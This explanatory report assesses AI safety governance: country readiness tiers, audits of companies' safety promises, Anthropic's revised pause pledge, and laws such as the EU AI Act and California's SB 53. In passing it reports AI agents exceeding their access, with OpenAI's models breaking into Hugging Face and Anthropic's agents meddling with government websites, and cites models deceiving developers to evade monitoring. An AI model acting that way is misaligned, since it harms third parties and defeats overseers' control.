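The assessors began with 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They looked for the answers in public documents, mainly laws, government announcements and the websites of official bodies. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. They describe a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements". They give no country an overall score and warn against reading the assessment as a ranking.

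| Dimension | Share of results in the top two tiers | Least common arrangement | Countries that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and the capacity to implement policy | 7 |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems | 6 |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
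| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on how AI systems are deployed | 5 |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for data, supply chains and open models | 5 |

The 51% is a share of indicator results, not of countries with good institutions. That dimension has four indicators, so 24 countries produce 96 results, of which 49 fall in the top two tiers. Most of the 49 come from writing standards, appointing regulators and passing laws. Sixteen countries have stable arrangements for setting and updating AI standards, but only seven have them for providing resources and carrying out policy.

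Countries are also better prepared to notice risks than to deal with them. Of the 24 countries, 16 have stable arrangements for monitoring signs of danger, but only about 40% have them for responding to, recovering from and learning from incidents. Only six have them for reporting incidents, so in the other 18, a company that narrowly avoids an incident may have no established way to warn others.

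The assessment also links indicators to particular risks. For catastrophic risks, including loss of control over AI, it identifies five: safety research, red teaming, deployment controls, independent verification, and cross-border warnings and exercises. Fewer than half of the countries have stable arrangements for any one of these, and only five countries have them for deployment controls. The assessment treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more urgent because they already do harm. It says catastrophic risks need advance assessment because people don't yet understand well what could trigger them.

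### Who did the scoring, and what a high tier means

The World Internet Conference is an organisation based in China. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came mostly from Chinese universities and the Beijing institute. Contributors included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which all develop AI. China is one of the 24 countries.

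That is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't justify ignoring the results. Because the countries aren't ranked, there is less to gain from favouring one. The criteria for each tier are public, and the assessors recorded a document, date and web address for every judgement, so a team from another country could repeat the assessment and check whether it gets the same tiers.

A more serious problem is that the tiers mostly reflect whether arrangements exist. To reach tier A on the resources indicator, for example, a country needs a permanent body or post responsible for AI governance and binding rules on the government's own use of AI. It also needs at least one of the following: a dedicated budget, a public register of the government's AI systems, AI training for civil servants, or an audit report. A country can therefore get an A for resources without a dedicated budget. If it has one, the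 size makes no difference, so £66 million and A$7.5 million count the same.

Several indicators require evidence of action. A country can't reach tier A for controls on deployment unless an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, which may partly explain why only five countries did. The assessors explicitly distinguish adopting a rule from implementing it. Still, one such action is enough, and they don't consider whether it came in time or prevented any harm. The scores also don't measure whether countries with high tiers cope better in a real emergency.

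Public documents also give an incomplete view. The assessors answered "no" whenever they found no evidence in their sources, though they acknowledge that the arrangement might still exist, so a secretive government will look less prepared than it is. The British institute, for example, shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. France, Germany and Italy all get credit for the same EU regulations, so one law can improve three countries' results. General cybersecurity laws don't count unless they mention AI, even though they might be very useful against an AI system that attacks hospitals.

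The assessment counts the work of companies and universities as well as governments. If a developer publishes the results of its own safety tests, its home country can score better on testing. This makes sense for some purposes, since the tests may make everyone safer. But a country could look well prepared because of one company's policy, which the company could change next year.

The data on laws and institutions stop at 31 August 2026, before the British Budget. Professional Security reported that, besides extra money for the AI Security Institute, the Budget included £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) put the whole AI security package at more than £415 million. The new unit should be easy to find for next year's assessment, since setting up a unit produces official documents.

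Deeper improvements to existing bodies may not change a country's readiness score. A country could multiply its institute's test budget by 20, and so discover that a new model can do 14 hours of a hacker's work instead of 2, and still stay in the same tier for resources. Another country, with a permanent AI body and binding rules for the government's own use of AI, could move from tier B to tier A on resources by publishing a list of the AI systems its ministries use.

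## Audits of whether companies keep their safety promises

A company's published safety policy can raise its home country's readiness score, so it matters whether the company follows the policy and how long it keeps the policy in place. Several groups have audited companies' safety promises, but the audits measured different things, so their scores aren't comparable, though people often quote them as if they were.

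Companies' safety promises vary in strength, fulfilment and durability, which don't always go together. A promise to run safety tests every month is stronger than one to run them "as appropriate", and it is durable if it still applies when the company wants to save money. A company can easily fulfil a weak promise, and it can avoid breaking a strong one by withdrawing it just before a test is due. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute was unusually specific, but the company reportedly came nowhere near fulfilling it.

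### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included searching their models for dangerous flaws, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft and labeling AI-generated images and audio. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept them.

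In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

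The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also report an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores average 17%.) A zero means that the researchers didn't find sufficient public evidence that a company had done what it promised, so the company may still have done it. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to publish details that could help thieves. Some of the 11 also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect.

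Secrecy can't explain all the zeros, though. For each of the three indicators on weight security, at least one company published enough to earn the point. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, which presumably didn't make the programme easier to evade.

High scores can mislead too. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but eight of the companies received all four points because they had no models that produce either. Those four points are 13% of the 30 available, the same as Apple's total score.

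Some of the promises were so vague that almost any effort would satisfy them. For instance, the companies had committed to "protecting children" without saying how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

These scores are weak evidence that companies heeded any warnings. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, but companies also report this to sell their models. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they changed because of it.

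### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was easier to check, which was to each publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on how a company will identify and limit severe risks from its models. The text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* lets companies change their approach later if they publicly explain why. More organisations had signed by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts four more, for a total of 20.

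The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit that runs a public tracker of the commitments, reported soon after the deadline that most of the original 16 had fallen short. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Their failures were quite different, since an early list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes a framework from Meta and a draft from xAI, but nothing from Mistral. The Midas Project also found that many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had addressed risks that experts warn about, such as biological weapons and models that only pretend to share their developers' goals.

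By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a policy for AI that runs on its devices. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

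About 60% of the signatories published the document they had promised. Much less is known about whether they follow it. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. But Anthropic's rating comes from its own answer to a survey, and the Institute says it can't independently verify such claims.

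### How much the frameworks promise

A company can meet the Seoul deadline with a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, measured how much the 12 published frameworks commit companies to. Its standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies have managed serious risks for decades.

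Each company's safety framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, such as whether the company states how much risk it will accept and whether anyone outside the company checks its safeguards. A commitment worded as "we will" scored higher than one worded as "we may consider". The criteria have different weights and fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

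The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The 54% suggests that most companies could promise far more without inventing anything. But even a company that copied every best practice would get only about half the available marks, so the whole industry is far from the standard. The composite scores highest on governance, at 75% against a median of 20%, probably because banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors that AI companies could imitate. It scores only 39% on analysing risks, where good methods may not exist yet.

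Some of the lowest scores concern the most serious warnings. The median score was 6% for measures against losing control of an AI system. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The table compares these results with the White House scores for the eight companies that appear in both studies.

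| Company | White House promises met, on public evidence to the end of 2024 | Strength of safety framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

OpenAI scored lower in Stelling and colleagues' study than in Wang and colleagues' because the studies used different tests, not because the company became less responsible. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that OpenAI had done what it told the White House it would do, and they accepted fairly modest evidence. Stelling and colleagues graded only what OpenAI promised to do, against a standard they call aspirational.

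A company can therefore break a promise without losing any points for strength. xAI's commitment to share the results of its safety tests still counts in its favour, even though it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report those results. A company with good safeguards but a short framework scores too low. The study also doesn't measure whether the promises are good ones. A company could score well for setting a danger threshold, even one so high that a model would reach it only after becoming dangerous.

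### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, gives each company a single grade that covers both its promises and its conduct. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The evidence includes test results, lawsuits, military contracts, whistleblowing policies and a survey that five of the companies answered.

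Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The Future of Life Institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades. The panel included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Zeng Yi, who led the assessment of 24 countries described earlier. The other members were Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li, Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur.

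The table shows the results next to those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which came out in December. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in July | Framework promised at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Published |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Published |
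| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Published |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No promise |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | Published |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No promise |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | Not published |

Every company graded both times except Meta scored lower in July, but the changes among the highest-scoring companies are too small to mean much. OpenAI lost 0.03 points, which moved it from C+ to C in the Institute's table, although the text of the same edition still lists it as a C+. The Institute had also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one expert.

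The fall in xAI's score is harder to dismiss because reviewers criticised the company over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. They also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The company's conduct therefore explains some of the decline, but its score may also have fallen because it didn't answer the Institute's survey, as it had for earlier editions.

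The overall grade hides large differences between areas. Anthropic received a C+ overall, but a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. No company scored higher than D+ in existential safety. That grade is more relevant than the overall one to whether companies are ready for the dangers in the main warnings.

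The grades are also a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises. Z.ai and Alibaba both received a D- for safety frameworks. Neither has one, but only Z.ai had promised to publish one.

### When a company changes its promise

In earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to pause. The third version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

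The old pledge was close to unconditional, but the 2025 version already included an exception. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from Anthropic "would be small". It would then admit the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate. Anthropic takes this reasoning further in the 2026 revision, arguing that if others are building equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards, pausing its own work would remove little of the danger and might leave less careful companies in the lead.

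Another argument for flexibility, which Stelling and colleagues mention in discussing the revision, is that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. If one bad test result would automatically stop a company's most important project, staff have a strong reason to read an unclear result as a good one. A company with more room for judgement may assess the danger more honestly.

Critics think the revision defeats the purpose of the policy. One Future of Life Institute reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments, and warned of a race to the bottom. If four companies each promise to pause only when the others do, they can all keep their promises without pausing.

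The critics are right about the pledge's purpose, because a promise to pause is most useful when a company has the most to lose by pausing, usually when a competitor is close behind. Anthropic may still be right that pausing alone would achieve little. If so, the original promise was a mistake and withdrawing it was sensible, but outsiders now have less reason to rely on the company's other promises. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model, though no pledge required it to. The delay shows that the company will sometimes slow down when it thinks it should, but not whether it would do so when it didn't want to.

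Anthropic made a bigger change than xAI or Google DeepMind, but it published detailed reasons, as the Seoul commitments require. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several smaller changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, so those two companies may have broken the Seoul promise while Anthropic kept it.

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities and a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Both were gone from the final version in August. In between, xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft. Google DeepMind, in its own revision, replaced the names of three internal oversight bodies with "appropriate governance function". It also removed a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress, from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

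To measure durability, an auditor could list a company's firm promises on a given date and check a year later which ones the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed. The auditor would also record whether the company explained each change, and whether the change came just before keeping the promise would have required a sacrifice. Companies also strengthen their frameworks. Google DeepMind, for example, has expanded its framework to cover manipulation and models it uses internally.

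None of the audits described here scores durability separately, which can make their results misleading. SaferAI's top score, 34%, went to Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which no longer applies. The Future of Life Institute's grade for Anthropic's safety framework rose from C+ in December to B- in July, although Anthropic had dropped the pause pledge in between. The reviewers may have thought the new version's detail outweighed the loss, but a reader who saw only the grades would think Anthropic's promises had become more dependable.

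### The graders' interests and choices

Many of the people who grade AI companies have opinions about what those companies should do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several members of the Index panel share significant concerns about advanced AI. Some indicators also give companies credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence, or for answering the Institute's own survey.

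SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest. It helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, then ranked that framework third of 12, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. The standard SaferAI uses comes from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the graders. The researchers disclose their work for G42 and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they were too generous. Wang and colleagues also published a justification for every score. The Index is harder to check because the Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential.

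The Index and the SaferAI study are not independent of each other either. The Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used evidence SaferAI had collected, though the Institute's own panel did the grading. If both put Anthropic first, their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had worked separately.

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their model weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint seems fair for some indicators, such as the one on preventing customers from training away a model's safeguards. But a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral promised to do in 2024.

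The choice of scoring weights can affect the results as much as the evidence does. SaferAI gives governance a quarter of the total. If it gave governance less than about 19% and divided the rest equally among the other three areas, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic. G42's third place also depends on governance, since it averages about 20% on the other three areas, against 23% for both Meta and Google DeepMind. In the White House study, seven of the 30 indicators concern public reporting and only three concern the security of model weights, so a company can earn more than twice as many points for reporting as for security.

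People reasonably disagree about which safeguards matter most, so no set of weights is correct, and a difference of one or two points between companies deserves little attention. The finding that no framework reaches 35% is much more robust, since no weighting of the four areas would lift any company above 50%.

### Better documents or better conduct

Grades can change what companies do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an interest in believing this, but it is plausible because companies compete for researchers who care about safety.

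The danger is that companies will improve whatever is easiest to improve. A company with the median SaferAI score could triple it by copying its competitors' best paragraphs, but this wouldn't make anyone safer until the company acted on them. In the White House study, a company could raise its score by describing security measures it had taken years before. Wang and colleagues defend relying on company documents partly because this gives companies control over their own scores. That control is fair to the companies but also makes the scores easier to manipulate.

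A company's conduct can fall well short of its whistleblowing policy. Meta's policy scored reasonably well for quality in the Index, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a person from criticising it. They found similar inconsistencies at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. Testing has the same problem. OpenAI arranges more outside testing than most of its competitors, but it told the Institute that this testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. A company can keep a promise to test a model before release and still let its own staff use the model for weeks before the testing is finished.

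Written promises are still useful. Employees can cite them when a manager wants to skip a test, and journalists can notice when they disappear. Some laws now penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, which makes a specific promise more valuable to the public but also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will". An auditor who rewards only firm wording creates the opposite incentive, though a bad grade hurts a company less than a fine does.

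To find out whether companies follow their safety frameworks, auditors need to see more than the companies publish. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance. Most other companies with frameworks promised less. A company that hires its own auditor can also decide how much of the report to publish.

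## Binding and voluntary measures compared

California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it, but developers decide most of what the framework contains. Other measures combine legal requirements and company discretion in different ways, so a scale describes them better than the two categories of binding and voluntary.

### Five points on a scale

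Scholars of international relations had the same problem with treaties. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, replaced the division between law and politics with three scales:

- Obligation is how firmly a rule binds people in law. Unconditional duties are at the top, duties with escape clauses are lower, and texts that explicitly deny any legal force are at the bottom.
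- Precision is how clearly a rule states what people must do. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, and "do not drive recklessly" is not.
- Delegation is how much power third parties, such as courts and agencies, have to interpret and apply the rule.

A measure can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone except the governments that signed it. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, bans "conspiracies in restraint of trade". That phrase is vague, but strong courts have worked out what it means case by case.

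Abbott and colleagues deliberately left how strict a rule is and whether people obey it out of their scale. Researchers couldn't use a scale that included obedience to test whether legal force makes people obey. A precise rule also isn't necessarily a strict one. A sign telling people to drive slowly may slow them down more than a 55 mph limit if they normally drive at 50 and take "slowly" to mean 40.

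Anyone judging preparedness also needs to know how large the penalty is and whether regulators have ever imposed it. Adding the five points into one score would be a mistake, because a high rating on one can go with a low rating on another. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that high precision may indicate low delegation, presumably because a very exact rule leaves a court little to decide.

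### Six measures compared

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the most power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and to restrict or withdraw a model. The duties are general, but Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice. They note that the code requires the developer to give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria.

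California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's RAISE Act is similar, but takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) singles out Illinois's SB 315 among the new state laws for requiring safety audits. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

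The sixth measure is the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. A dash in the table marks an uncoded point.

| Measure | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Largest fine | Fines possible by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | High | Medium: general duties, detailed code | High: the Commission can fine developers and withdraw models | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Yes, since August |
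| California SB 53 | High | High for deadlines, low for safeguards | Medium: the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | Yes, since January |
| New York RAISE Act | High | High for deadlines, low for safeguards | Medium: the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | High | – | Medium: safety audits | – | – |
| Korea AI Basic Act | High | Low | Medium: a ministry can order corrections | 30 million won (about $20,000) | No |
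| White House accord | Low | Low | Low: each company chooses its auditor | None | No |

The labels are judgements, and another coder might reasonably choose a label one step higher or lower in some cases. Abbott and colleagues warn that their own ordering of treaties is only indicative.

### What California's law requires

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but only the larger developers can be fined under SB 53.

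AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, is more precise about some duties than others. A large developer must explain any important change to its framework within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. But the framework only has to describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics, such as danger thresholds, outside testing and the security of model weights, so a developer with a weak approach can comply by describing it accurately.

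A developer that publishes a framework must follow it. This turns a voluntary commitment into a legal duty, but only while the commitment stays in the framework. Suppose a developer has promised to pause if a model passes a certain threshold, and its next model is about to pass it. The developer could delete the promise, continue training, and publish the new framework with its reasons a few weeks later. If it followed the new version, it would probably not have broken the law. The statute would still ensure that the public learns of the change, which is useful.

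The reporting duty is also narrower than it sounds. A "critical safety incident" means one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
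3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to make it do so, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. As far as the public knows, the attack killed or injured no one, and nobody has reported damage near $1 billion. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the attack only if it fitted the fourth definition. Lawyers could argue about whether the models deceived OpenAI and whether the behaviour showed a greater risk of catastrophe, so a law on catastrophic AI risk may not have required OpenAI to report the year's best-known AI incident.

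### What the companies promised at the White House

The accord is 308 words long, according to AP. In it, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promise four layers of control, which the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. Each company will monitor what its models can do and prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor will assess both, and an independent board committee will oversee everyone involved.

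The signatories wrote that it might make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Until then, the companies alone decide whether they have kept their commitments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or single testing method. The White House did not directly answer when AP asked how it would monitor the companies.

Voluntary measures can be much more precise than the accord. According to the UK government, companies at Seoul in 2024 promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The accord's four layers include neither thresholds nor a promise to stop.

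On audits, though, the accord is stricter than SB 53. Its signatories promise the White House that they will have an independent auditor, while SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties. A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 without hiring an auditor. Because a measure's legal force is a poor guide to how strict it is, Abbott and colleagues treated legal force and strictness separately.

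The accord may also have more legal force than its signatories intended. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could punish a company that breaks a public promise. But the FTC would have to show that the company broke its promise, and it's hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead a new federal task force that Trump said would keep the United States dominant in AI.

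### When is a fine large enough?

The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so it brought in that amount in less than two hours. OpenAI, with revenue of $13.07 billion, did so in about 40 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would have been $138 million for Anthropic and $392 million for OpenAI, or about 11 days' revenue for either.

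A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is greater than what it would gain by breaking the rule. If a proper safety report costs $100,000 to write, the company will write it to avoid a $1 million fine as long as the chance of being fined is above 10%.

Suppose that OpenAI's framework required it to delay a model for six weeks, and that the delay would cost it a tenth of its revenue over that period. At its 2025 revenue rate, it would lose about $150 million. Delaying would be cheaper than risking the EU's maximum fine if the chance of paying that fine were above 38%. In California, even if OpenAI were certain to be fined, a court would have to find about 150 separate violations for the maximum fines to match the loss from the delay.

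SB 53's fine is therefore large enough to enforce its paperwork requirements but too small to enforce the promises that would matter most in an emergency. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would violate a company's own framework. It's also uncertain how courts would count violations. If each day of unsafe training counted separately, the total fine could become serious.

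California's legislature had passed a much harsher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that SB 1047 capped fines at 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of compute to train, the caps would be $100 million and $300 million. SB 1047 also required a yearly independent audit.

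A well-known company that breaks the law usually faces consequences beyond the fine, and the calculation leaves them out. A lawsuit by California's attorney general would embarrass a developer, worry its customers and give injured people evidence for their own lawsuits. The EU can withdraw a model from the market, whereas SB 53 only lets California sue for money over unsafe conduct. Withdrawal is the stronger deterrent because a company can't budget for a ban as it can for a fine.

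### Federal attempts to override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

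President Trump then tried other ways to limit state AI laws, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state laws. Neither measure is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that the president and the FTC have no authority to cancel a state's law.

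Pressure can work without that authority. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that a frontier AI bill much like SB 53 was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee with no votes against it, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress may still preempt state laws. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on a House proposal in June. Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan followed in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws in the table. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws that protect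 people more than the federal one. She has not released the full text.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a federal law would probably still need Trump's agreement.

### What enforcement there had been

By early December 2026, California had been able to fine developers for 11 months, and the EU had been able to for four. That is a short time to investigate a company and win a case, so even if neither had fined anyone, that would be weak evidence that regulators were unwilling to impose fines.

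California's law also keeps much of the relevant evidence secret. Companies send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them. The Office doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. A lawsuit by the attorney general would be public, but a warning that led a company to correct its framework might not be. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported or should have reported.

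The actions against developers that made news in the autumn mostly relied on older or more general powers. AP reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over dangers to consumers. According to Crowell & Moring, private antitrust suits had accused developers of coordinating to slow AI development. The Cato Institute likens export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to a ban from the market.

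When Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had meddled with US government websites, the White House told AP that notifying the government and fixing the problem were "not optional". None of the accord's four layers requires a company to notify anyone. The US government can force a developer to act, but no published rule specifies when it will. The Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, worries that the lack of a rule gives the executive branch too much freedom to punish companies.

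### Why counting laws misleads

According to Broadband Breakfast, the economist Trevor Wagener of CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Such a count gives SB 53 the same weight as any other state AI law, even one unrelated to catastrophe.

A count also doesn't show whether the laws have any effect yet. A count of the five laws in the table above would include New York's, which was not in force in December 2026, and Korea's, whose fines the government had suspended.

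The number of AI laws can also stay the same while the laws get weaker. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC, quoted in Broadband Breakfast, complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

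Some measures are later withdrawn, so a running total that only adds new ones would overstate how many remain in force. Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now marks it as defunct. Trump's administration also cancelled a requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government.

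Counting duties would measure preparedness better than counting laws. For each measure recommended in a warning, such as an outside audit or the reporting of near misses, one can ask which developers must do it today, who checks, and what happens if they don't. In December 2026, California required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but not to show anyone that it was good enough.

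### The case for voluntary measures

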